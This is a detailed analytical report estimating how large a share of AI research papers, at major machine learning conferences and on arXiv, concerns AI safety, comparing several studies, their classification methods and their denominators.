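Safety's share rose in all nine countries. The increase was smallest in the United States, which started from a relatively high level, and largest in India, which had very few safety articles in 2019. Missing data for 2024 could affect these numbers if safety articles reach the corpus earlier or later than other articles, which is a real possibility because preprints and journal articles come from different sources.

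Safety's share of AI research grew less in the nine countries combined than in any one of them except the United States. Assuming even growth within each country, the combined share rose from about 2 percent in 2019 to just under 3 percent in 2024, a factor of about 1.4. It didn't rise more because AI research grew fastest in India and China, where safety is a small part of it. These two countries made up a growing part of the total, which held down the combined share even though safety's share rose in both. The combined figure is approximate because an article with authors in several countries is counted once for each country.

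### Still a small part of the whole

"Still a drop in the bucket", the title of ETO's 2025 post, fairly describes safety's size. Even if safety's share in 2023 was as high as 5 percent, 19 out of 20 AI articles were about something else. After years of fast growth, safety was still far smaller than most of the topics it is compared with. The current data contain about 56,000 safety articles for 2019 to 2024, against more than 130,000 on large language models and nearly 200,000 on medical uses of AI.

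The gap between the number of safety articles and the number of all AI articles also widened while safety's share was rising. Between 2017 and 2022, yearly output grew by about 5,700 articles in safety and by about 157,000 in AI research as a whole. About one in 28 of the added articles was on safety, which raised the annual share because safety had accounted for only about one in 72 AI articles in 2017.

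## What share of papers at the main machine learning conferences is about safety?

Safety made up about 6 percent of the papers that leading AI conferences accepted in 2025, and about 8 percent of those that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. These figures come from two 2026 studies, which both used a language model to classify every accepted paper by its title and abstract, under a narrow definition of safety. Both studies found a share of 1.5 percent in 2023. They report each year separately, so they show when the share grew, which is hard to see in ETO's pooled figure for six years.

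### The AI Safety Research Tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public website and dataset. The tracker's makers built it because they couldn't find a dataset that measured how much safety research the main conferences publish. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025.

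DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, which the tracker describes as "frontier & misalignment"; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which includes everything else. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and rated how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

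| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 16,042 papers, of which 114 were about safety. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted almost nine times that many safety papers.

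The tracker's makers published their instructions to the model, their code and the model's stated reason for every label, so anyone can look up a paper and dispute its class. They revised the instructions several times until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. But the post gives no error rate and describes no comparison with human readers or a second model. It also calls the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy".

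### Silva and Oduro's ten conferences

Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly and covered more conferences, though fewer years. Their collection has 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. About 76 percent come from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and the general AI conference AAAI. Another 21 percent come from three conferences on language processing, and the remaining 2.5 percent from three on ethics and society. The collection is close to complete where official totals exist. It has 5,286 papers from NeurIPS 2025, which accepted 5,290 according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

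Their instructions include rules for borderline papers. Interpretability research counts as safety if it offers general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the authors studied only a toy model. Explanations meant for people affected by a decision count as ethics. Methods of training a model without exposing private data also count as ethics, but attacks that extract training data from a large language model count as safety.

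The papers were sorted in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assigned every paper to one of four classes. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover dropped ones. It kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics, together 12.1 percent of the collection.

In the second stage, another version of the same model read only these papers, with much longer instructions and worked examples of difficult cases. It rated the safety or ethics concern in each paper as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Removing the papers in which the concern was a side note left 2,182 confirmed safety papers, or 69 percent of those from the first stage. The second model could record that a paper belonged in a different class but couldn't move it, so any safety paper that the first stage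 had mistaken for ethics stayed in ethics.

| Year | Accepted papers | Confirmed safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number for 2021 and 2022 is what remains of the 2,182 after subtracting the other years.

The share rose 13-fold over these years because the number of safety papers grew 38-fold while the total number of papers grew only 2.9-fold. The three ethics conferences barely affect the result, since the 2025 share is still 6.4 percent without them.

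### How far two models agreed

The second model that Silva and Oduro used to test the labels was Google's Gemma 4, which had the same instructions. They report the agreement between the models both as a percentage and as Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means that the models agreed no more often than they would have if each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values above 0.80 indicate almost perfect agreement.

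The correction matters because both models rejected most papers, so they would often agree by chance. In the first stage, DeepSeek kept 12.1 percent of papers as safety or ethics, and Gemma would have kept 12.5 percent. Two models that picked papers at random at these rates would still agree on about 78 percent of them. The actual agreement was 98 percent, which is about nine tenths of the way from 78 to 100, so κ was 0.89. When the models had to choose among all four classes, κ was also high, at 0.85.

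The second stage did worse. The models agreed on 85 percent of the papers about whether the safety or ethics concern was more than a side note, but κ was only 0.46. DeepSeek had let 77 percent of the papers through, and when most answers are yes, two models often agree by luck. Working backwards from the formula, chance agreement was about 72 percent:

(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

Some statisticians consider κ too harsh when one answer dominates. Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for such cases, was 0.79 for the same labels.

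For chance agreement to be as high as 72 percent, Gemma must have accepted about 91 percent of the papers, so nearly every disagreement was about a paper that Gemma accepted and DeepSeek rejected. If Gemma had accepted safety papers at the same rate as papers in the whole group, it would have confirmed about 2,900 instead of 2,182, and the pooled share for 2020 to 2025 would have been 4.2 percent instead of 3.1 percent.

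One of the two researchers read the disputed papers and agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases from the second stage, which supports the lower count. The researcher agreed with DeepSeek in only 12 of 30 disputes from the first stage. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped, such as one that used "bias" in the statistical sense. These errors matter less because the second stage can still remove the paper.

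These checks are much weaker at finding safety papers that the first stage missed. The first-stage sample contained 100 papers from each of the four classes, so it included only 200 of the 60,916 papers that DeepSeek had dropped. The reader found no wrongly dropped papers among the disputes, but even an error-free sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. If DeepSeek had wrongly dropped 1 percent of the 60,916, the totals would be missing about 600 safety or ethics papers.

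### The second stage matters most in the early years

Silva and Oduro also compared the share of papers that the first stage kept as safety papers with the share that the second stage confirmed. The confirmed share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower in every year. They conclude that the growth doesn't come from the generous settings of the first stage, because the two shares rise in parallel.

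The parallel lines support a rise of about six percentage points between 2020 and 2025, but not a 13-fold increase. Adding 1.5 to 2 points to both ends gives a first-stage share of 2 to 2.5 percent in 2020 and about 8 percent in 2025, a three- to fourfold increase. Most of the difference comes from 2020, when the second stage confirmed at most about a quarter of the papers that the first stage had kept as safety, compared with about four fifths in 2025.

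Silva and Oduro interpret this to mean that safety was a side note in most of the early papers that touched on it, and became the main subject as the field grew. Another possibility is that the second stage was too strict with early papers, which described the same concerns in other words. The κ of 0.46 is consistent with this second explanation, but the human reader's judgements support the first. The tracker's results also support the first, since its share for 2020, based on a single round of labelling, was 0.7 percent, much closer to the confirmed 0.5 percent than to 2 percent.

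### Multiples that start from a handful of papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the rise in safety's share from 0.33 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026 as "roughly a 25-fold increase". But the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the classifier missed three other safety papers that year, the increase would be 19-fold, and if three of the nine were not about safety, it would be 38-fold.

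Chance creates further uncertainty, even though the tracker counted every accepted paper. Luck partly determines which papers researchers finish by the deadline and which ones reviewers like. For 9 papers out of 2,701, a 95 percent confidence interval that accounts for this luck runs from about 0.18 to 0.63 percent. Dividing the 2026 share by each end of that range gives an increase of between 13-fold and 48-fold.

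The next table does the same for other starting years.

| Study and period | Safety papers in the first year | Share multiplied by | Range from chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 2019 to 2026 | 9 | 25 | 13 to 48 |
| Tracker, 2020 to 2025 | 26 | 8.6 | 5.9 to 12.5 |
| Silva and Oduro, 2020 to 2025 | 34 | 13 | 9 to 18 |
| Tracker, 2023 to 2025 | 101 | 4.0 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| Silva and Oduro, 2023 to 2025 | 160 | 4.3 | 3.7 to 5.0 |

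One study shows an increase of about 9-fold from 2020 to 2025 and the other 13-fold, but their ranges overlap, and a few papers in 2020 could account for the difference. The additional conferences in Silva and Oduro's study may also have started from a lower share. If both studies had labelled the papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS identically, the additional conferences would have accepted only 8 safety papers out of 3,277 in 2020.

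The two studies show nearly the same growth from 2023, about fourfold in two years. This is the better figure to quote for growth. The rise in percentage points is also stable, because the starting share is so small that its uncertainty hardly matters. The tracker's share rose by 8.0 points between 2019 and 2026, and using either end of the interval for 2019 gives 7.7 or 8.2 points.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

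In both studies, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to about 4 percent in 2024, a factor of 2.7. Chance can't explain the increase, since the tracker's factor lies between 2.2 and 3.4 even after allowing for random variation in both years' counts.

After the 2024 jump, the share kept rising at nearly the same pace. In the tracker, it gained 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026, compared with only 1.2 in the four years from 2019 to 2023.

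The change is clearer if we count only the papers that the conferences added each year. Between 2022 and 2023, the three conferences in the tracker added 1,621 papers, of which 53, or 3 percent, were about safety. The comparison continues in the next table.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers added, tracker | 2,286 | 3,344 |
| Safety papers added, tracker | 269 (11.8%) | 374 (11.2%) |
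| Papers added, Silva and Oduro | 3,777 | 5,647 |
| Safety papers added, Silva and Oduro | 420 (11.1%) | 702 (12.4%) |

Since 2023, about one in nine of the additional papers has been about safety. If that continued, the share of safety papers would rise more and more slowly and level off at 11 or 12 percent.

A change in what reviewers accept is unlikely to be the main cause. NeurIPS accepted 24.5 percent of submissions in 2025 and describes this rate as in line with earlier years. If safety papers were as likely to be accepted as other papers in 2023, reviewers would have needed to accept about two thirds of them in 2024 to multiply their share by 2.7 through acceptance alone. Researchers must have submitted many more safety papers. Neither study covers rejected papers, so a smaller change in what reviewers accept could still have contributed.

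The timing of the jump fits the rise of chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and conference papers appear long after researchers begin the work. For example, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a submission deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September for a conference in December. ICLR and ICML close submissions and meet earlier than NeurIPS. On a similar schedule, researchers would have finished most of the papers for the 2024 conferences between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Silva and Oduro point out that the jump also agrees with accounts that date safety's rise as an institution to 2023.

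The definition of safety probably also accounts for some of the jump. Silva and Oduro class attacks on image classifiers under reliability but attacks on large language models under safety. When a researcher switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models, their papers therefore began to count as safety research, even if the research problem had changed little. Few papers from 2019 or 2020 could have met a narrow definition that refers to highly capable systems, because few systems were capable enough to qualify at the time.

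### Two studies, but not two independent measurements

The two studies report similar shares, with 1.5 percent in both for 2023, 4.2 and 4.0 percent for 2024, and 6.1 and 6.4 percent for 2025. But the studies have so much in common that their results would probably agree even if both were wrong.

The two studies cover largely the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's collection, and the two studies have the same number of papers from those three conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper for 2024.

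They also used nearly the same definitions. Both sorted papers into four classes with almost identical names and used the words "frontier" and "misalignment" to describe their safety class. Silva and Oduro's 19 safety topics include all 17 of the tracker's, and the other two are auditing and evaluations of harm and trustworthiness. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their topics from published research agendas, but the overlap suggests that the two schemes have a common origin.

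Finally, both used DeepSeek models. Models from one developer tend to share training data and behave similarly, so they are likely to make the same mistakes on the same abstracts.

The result is repeatable, since two teams found similar shares using different instructions, one with a single round of labelling and the other with two. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording of a prompt, and it also holds beyond the three largest conferences. Gemma's high agreement with DeepSeek in the first stage is better evidence that the labels are sound, because Gemma comes from another developer, although it was given the same definitions.

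ICLR authors choose a subject area for their own paper, which allows a rough check without a language model. abinzzz (2026), a personal website that catalogues conference papers, lists 755 ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026 under "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", or 8.3 percent of the 9,054 ICLR papers it lists for those years. The tracker's share for all its conferences over the same two years is 7.2 percent.

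The match is partly luck, because the ICLR area includes fairness and privacy, which the tracker would put under ethics, and leaves out interpretability, which has a separate area with another 355 papers. Some safety papers will also have gone into the area for large language models. Still, the areas authors chose show that several percent of ICLR papers deal with safety and closely related subjects, so the topic's size is not just a result of language models misclassifying vague abstracts. The website combines the two years, so its figures can't be used to measure growth.

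### The missing conference in 2026

The 8.3 percent share for 2026 is based on two conferences that have grown very quickly. ICLR (2026) reports 5,357 accepted papers, 45 percent more than the year before. Subtracting these from the tracker's total leaves about 6,600 papers for ICML, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Together, the two conferences accepted 72 percent more papers than in 2025, so the number of safety papers had to grow by more than 72 percent for their share to rise.

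How much more is uncertain, because *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives yearly numbers only for the three conferences combined, though it reports that their shares are similar. If ICLR and ICML both had the average share of 6.1 percent in 2025, they accepted about 420 safety papers that year, and the 999 they accepted in 2026 were 2.4 times as many. On that assumption, safety papers made up 11.5 percent of the growth in their accepted papers, which continues the pattern of the two previous years.

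No count of safety papers at NeurIPS 2026 seems to have appeared by 5 December. The conference sent out its decisions in September but runs from 6 to 12 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Silva and Oduro also collected papers from 2026, but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their papers.

The missing NeurIPS papers could change the 2026 share somewhat. Suppose NeurIPS accepted as many papers in 2026 as in 2025. If 6.1 percent of them were about safety, matching the tracker's overall share for 2025, the 2026 share for all three conferences would be 7.6 percent. If 10 percent were, it would be 8.8 percent. The full-year share would fall back to its 2025 level only if NeurIPS accepted about 50 safety papers out of more than 5,000.

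## What share of AI preprints on arXiv is about safety?

About 2.5 percent of the computer science papers posted on arXiv in 2025 were about AI safety, up from about 0.5 percent in 2022. These shares are the number of papers found by a keyword search from *A genealogy of AI safety*, divided by arXiv's totals. They are lower than the shares at the main conferences, partly because the totals cover all of computer science, including databases and networks. Among AI papers alone, safety's share in 2025 was probably between 3 and 5 percent.

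### Why arXiv has no ready answer

arXiv had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page. Each belongs to at least one subject category, and rOpenSci, a group that makes software for researchers, publishes the full list of categories. There is one for AI (cs.AI), one for machine learning (cs.LG), one for language processing (cs.CL) and one for computer vision (cs.CV), but none for safety. Safety papers are scattered across these four and several others, including security and "computers and society".

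Many papers also appear in more than one category. arXiv's *Authors and titles for recent submissions* for May 2025 includes GoT-R1, a paper on image generation, under all four AI categories and under multimedia. Adding up the four categories would count that paper four times. If the average AI paper appeared in two of the four, the sum would be twice the real number of papers, and safety's share would appear to be half its true size.

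Safety papers can also be counted twice, which inflates the numerator. *Constructive Alignment*, the first paper in arXiv's cs.AI list *Authors and titles for July 2026*, also appears under "computers and society", so searching both categories and adding the results would count it twice.

With no category to rely on, researchers have to search for safety papers by keyword, and the result depends on which words they choose.

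### One search instead of twenty-three

*A genealogy of AI safety* traces the field's history through 323 dated events and uses arXiv counts to show how much attention each line of research received. The counting began with a separate search for each of 23 research topics, using synonyms in titles and abstracts within suitable categories.

Adding up the 23 results counted many papers several times because some topics are part of others. For example, activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals, is part of interpretability, and a general search for alignment overlapped with nearly every other search. The single combined query counts each paper only once.

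Replacing the overly general search term "interpretability" with phrases such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" cut that topic's count severalfold, to 69 papers for 2021 and 657 for 2025. The author also excluded the truthfulness search from the field's total because it mostly returned ordinary language-processing papers on factual errors.

The combined search found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, almost 11 times as many. Chance affects these counts less than the conference counts, which start from a few dozen papers or fewer. It adds an uncertainty of about 10 percent either way to the 2021 count.

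The choice of search terms remains a larger source of error, because the search probably misses more of the older safety papers than of the recent ones. The author notes that agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, barely shows up on arXiv before 2024 because the name is newer than the research. Searching for today's phrases therefore tends to exaggerate growth.

If, for example, the search caught 80 percent of safety papers in 2025 but only half of them in 2022, the true numbers would be about 4,770 and 850, a 5.6-fold increase instead of the 8.9-fold increase in the raw counts. That would still be three times the growth of computer science papers on arXiv over the same years. The total also depends on whether papers about training models on human preferences count as safety papers.

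### What an earlier keyword count found

Juric and colleagues ran a similar search in January 2020, but in the databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They searched for 11 topics, including explainability, fairness, privacy, ethics and policy, and adjusted the wording for Scopus until about 90 percent of the papers in their samples were relevant. This check could catch false positives but could not show how many safety papers the searches had missed.

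Interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to the measured growth. Papers on AI policy were rare until 2018. There was little work on making systems safe to interrupt or on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

Much of the growth seems to have come from general machine learning. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical safety papers than any other journal (249), and common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). Many of these papers were probably about making ordinary prediction models easier to understand. They could pass a 90 percent relevance check for interpretability and still have little to do with the problems the 2026 search was meant to capture.

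Juric and colleagues did not divide by the total number of AI papers, so their results can't show whether safety's share was rising. They listed the growing number of publishing outlets as a source of bias. They also warned that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only as preprints or blog posts. A count of arXiv papers includes the preprints but not the blog posts.

### Dividing by arXiv's own totals

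arXiv's yearly statistics for computer science count each paper once, however many computer science categories it appears in. They give papers that belong mainly to computer science separately from cross-lists, which are papers from other fields, such as statistics or physics, that also appear under computer science. *Article statistics for 2022* gives 70,084 articles and 11,907 cross-lists, or 81,991 papers in all. *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 and 15,395, or 152,218. Safety's share was therefore:

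2022: 427 / 81,991 = 0.52%

2025: 3,813 / 152,218 = 2.50%

The share rose 4.8-fold in three years. Leaving out the cross-lists gives 0.6 and 2.8 percent, which is nearly the same increase.

The next table adds the other years and a second denominator, all arXiv submissions in every field. Only the computer science shares for 2022 and 2025 use complete yearly counts.

| Year | Safety papers found | Share of computer science papers | Share of all arXiv submissions |
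|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | about 0.5% | about 0.2% |
| 2022 | 427 | 0.5% | about 0.2% |
| 2023 | 890 | about 0.9% | about 0.4% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | about 1.8% | about 0.9% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 2.5% | 1.1–1.5% |

The 2023 and 2024 shares for computer science assume that the number of papers grew evenly between the two counted years. The 2021 share assumes that the number grew from 2021 to 2022 at the yearly rate implied by January figures, which rose from 4,271 in *Article statistics for 2020* to 5,503 two years later.

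The totals for all of arXiv are rougher. arXiv received 123,523 submissions in 2017. In September 2024 it received 20,569, a rate of about 247,000 a year. The table's totals for the years in between are based on even growth. The 2025 total is given as a range of 250,000 to 346,000 because submissions rose steeply between September 2024 and September 2026, and the figures for those two months do not show how much of the rise came in 2025.

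Safety's share certainly rose under this denominator too, though its exact size is uncertain. For the share to have stayed flat between 2022 and 2025, arXiv as a whole would have had to grow 8.9-fold, but its monthly submissions only quadrupled in the decade from September 2016 to September 2026.

### Counting only the AI categories

The best denominator would be the number of papers in cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.CL and cs.CV, with each paper counted once. arXiv's yearly computer science pages don't list these categories separately, but the computer science total includes every paper in them. Safety's share of AI papers for 2025 therefore can't be lower than 2.5 percent, provided the safety papers are in those four categories.

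| If the four categories held this part of computer science papers | Safety's share in 2022 | Safety's share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Three quarters | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Two thirds | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Half | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The real shares would be slightly lower if some of the safety papers appear only in other categories, such as security. Even so, the 3,813 safety papers from 2025 make up between 1.1 and 5 percent of the total, depending on which papers the total includes.

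The AI categories may have grown faster than computer science as a whole, which would make the rise in safety's share smaller than the table suggests. But this faster growth could not plausibly have cancelled the rise. Even if every computer science paper in 2025 had been in one of the four AI categories, those categories would have needed fewer than about 17,000 papers in 2022 to have grown as fast as safety. That is only a fifth of that year's computer science papers, far too few for categories that include machine learning, computer vision and language processing.

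At the main conferences, safety papers made up about 6 percent of the total in 2025, a higher share than any of these estimates. The keyword search may have missed some safety papers, and reviewers may accept safety papers more readily than others, either of which could explain part of the gap. The number of safety papers on arXiv grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it rose 2.5-fold, and their share at the conferences also jumped that year.

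### A denominator that doubled in two years

arXiv is now growing so quickly that growth alone could lower safety's share of its papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. September submissions took about eight years to double, then doubled again in two. Boboris, who announced new limits on arXiv's behalf, attributed part of the increase to AI tools that make some parts of research faster and easier.

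闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that submissions to cs.AI increased more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while arXiv's other categories roughly doubled. 闻乐 also reported that arXiv complained of "thin papers", which are narrow and have little content, and "salami papers", which split one study into several submissions.

Thin papers written with AI tools can reduce safety's share even if safety research doesn't shrink. Suppose arXiv receives 10,000 AI papers in a month, and 250 of them, or 2.5 percent, are about safety. A few months later, people use AI tools to write another 5,000 thin papers, of which 50 are about safety. There are now 300 safety papers, 20 percent more than before, but they make up 2 percent of the 15,000 AI papers.

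Conversely, if safety researchers split their studies into more papers than other researchers do, safety's share will rise without any additional research. A keyword search can't distinguish a thin paper from a substantial one, and neither can a language model given only the title and abstract.

arXiv's running total of 2,980,812 submissions seems to leave out papers that moderators rejected, because that total plus the 2,431 articles arXiv imported from elsewhere equals the number of articles available on the site. The monthly figures probably leave them out too.

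### The limit on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month, including rejected ones. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and Gault (2026) reported that moderators were struggling to keep up. Since 2024, arXiv has also limited submitters to three papers in the process at once.

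arXiv submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. telescoper (2026), a blog about astronomy and research publishing, predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different co-authors submit.

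If the limit starts to hold back submissions, arXiv's totals will become a poorer measure of how much research people are doing. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. The limit could also change safety's share, but the direction is hard to predict. The share would rise if the most prolific submitters mostly write about other subjects, and fall if many of them work on safety.

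Since late 2025, arXiv has required computer science review articles and position papers (which argue for a view instead of reporting new results) to pass peer review before it will post them. The Decoder reported that ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology. If position papers are more common in safety than in the rest of AI research, the rule will lower safety's share, but it could have affected only the last few months of the 2025 count.

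Safety's share in 2026 will depend heavily on the denominator. If computer science papers double between 2024 and 2026, as arXiv's monthly submissions did, there will be about 248,000 of them in 2026, and keeping safety's share at 2.5 percent would take about 6,200 safety papers. That is 63 percent more than in 2025. Safety papers grew by 74 percent the year before, so the share could well hold steady or rise. Matching the growth of cs.AI alone, which has grown sixfold since 2024, would take more than 13,000 safety papers in 2026, over three times as many as in 2025.

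## Does the rise survive a different definition of safety?

Safety's share has risen under nearly every definition, but by very different amounts. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, it grew 13-fold between 2020 and 2025 under their narrow definition. Counting AI ethics papers as well reduces the rise to 2.4-fold, and a keyword count of "responsible AI" papers shows almost no rise. Part of the growth under the narrow definition comes from the field's move to language models, since some research problems count as safety only when the system is a language model.

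### Why the broad definition gave the lower figure

ETO's broad definition produced a share of about 2 percent, while the narrow conference counts produced 6 to 8 percent, even though a broad definition takes in more papers. Most of this gap comes from the different years covered. ETO's figure pools six years ending in 2022 or 2023, whereas the conference figures are for 2025 and 2026. The next table pools the AI Safety Research Tracker's yearly counts in the same way as ETO's figure.

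| Years | ETO (broad definition, all AI articles) | Tracker (narrow definition, three conferences) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 (tracker from 2019) | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 2019–2024 | about 3% | 1.9% |

Over the same years, the broad definition gives the higher share. The conference share looks larger only in a comparison between its newest year and ETO's average over older years.

The two collections also differ, which makes the gap in the table smaller than the definitions alone would. ETO's total includes many applied studies, which probably lower its share. A broad definition gives a much higher share at leading conferences, such as the 12 percent that Chalkidis and Søgaard found for 2025. ETO's definition would probably also give well over 3 percent if applied only to recent conference papers.

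### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition. They found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection, or 79 percent of those from the conferences both teams covered.

Roytburg and Miller defined safety research for their language model as work on the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. This definition includes a paper on making a language model produce less harmful content but excludes one on ordinary cybersecurity. They gave the model only papers that matched their keywords. Some keywords are specific to safety, such as "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem", but others are common across machine learning, such as "out-of-distribution" and "validation".

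Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly. They put work that makes ordinary models more robust or easier to explain in a separate reliability class, although they acknowledge that older safety agendas include robustness. The table shows how they classified Roytburg and Miller's papers in their first round of labelling.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
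|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams largely agree on which papers count as ethics, but Silva and Oduro count only about a quarter of the other team's safety papers as safety. Even that share is too high, because their second round rejected about three in ten of the papers the first had classed as safety.

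Adding the reliability class to safety would raise the agreement to 58 percent. Most of the remaining papers are in general machine learning, and Silva and Oduro say these use safety vocabulary in another sense. Their example is conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error but avoids actions for which it has little data. A paper on such a method may mention safety throughout but have nothing to do with misaligned or misused AI.

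The two teams disagreed about most of the safety papers even though each applied its own definition consistently. Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their model's decisions by hand. The two annotators agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Silva and Oduro's two models also agreed closely in the first round.

A broader definition doesn't guarantee a larger count, either. Roytburg and Miller kept 6.3 percent of their collection as safety or ethics, while Silva and Oduro confirmed 9.2 percent of theirs. One reason is that Roytburg and Miller's data did not yet include NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, when safety's share was high. Another is that their keyword search misses some safety papers. It found 91 percent of them in a test on hand-labelled papers, but those papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so it probably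 finds a smaller share in an ordinary collection.

The comparison pools all the years, so it shows how much the definitions differ but not whether safety's share grew under the broader one. The best evidence on growth comes from yearly counts that include neighbouring topics.

### Adding AI ethics

Silva and Oduro counted ethics papers with the same method, which makes it easy to widen the count.

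| | 2020 | 2025 | Share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 13 |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 1.3 |
| Both | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) | 2.4 |

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, but the total number of accepted papers almost tripled, so the ethics share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. Safety overtook ethics in 2025.

The combined share rose by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for safety alone. Its multiple is smaller because the combined count starts from ten times as many papers. The share of the field working on preventing harm from AI increased greatly under either definition, but the 13-fold increase applies only to safety papers, which were nearly absent in 2020.

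Another advantage of the combined count is that it doesn't depend on the line between safety and ethics, which is partly a matter of convention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the proceedings of two conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from a list of 35 labs and some individual researchers. In effect, the study sorted papers largely by who had published them. The ethics papers focused more on present injustice and the safety papers more on anticipated risks, but both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

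The ethics share grew slightly while the safety share rose. It would have fallen if researchers had only begun to describe ethics work as safety work, so relabelling can't explain much of safety's growth.

### A count that stayed flat

Stanford HAI's 2026 *AI Index* gives a less dramatic picture. It uses keywords to find papers on responsible AI at six conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, and two on ethics, AIES and FAccT. The topic has four parts: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. A paper can count towards more than one.

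Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI made up about 8 percent of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025 and says this share has been flat since 2019. The shares in the next table are HAI's counts for all six conferences divided by Silva and Oduro's totals for the same conferences.

| Year | Responsible AI papers | Share | Security and safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
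| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

The shares are somewhat above 8 percent because more than half the papers at the two ethics conferences are about responsible AI. The overall share in 2025 was barely higher than in 2020. The share for security and safety grew only 1.3-fold over the five years, despite a jump between 2023 and 2024, when the narrow counts also jumped.

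Some of this difference arises because Stanford HAI counts papers on explainability, fairness and privacy. These topics were already established in 2020, so the count could not easily multiply.

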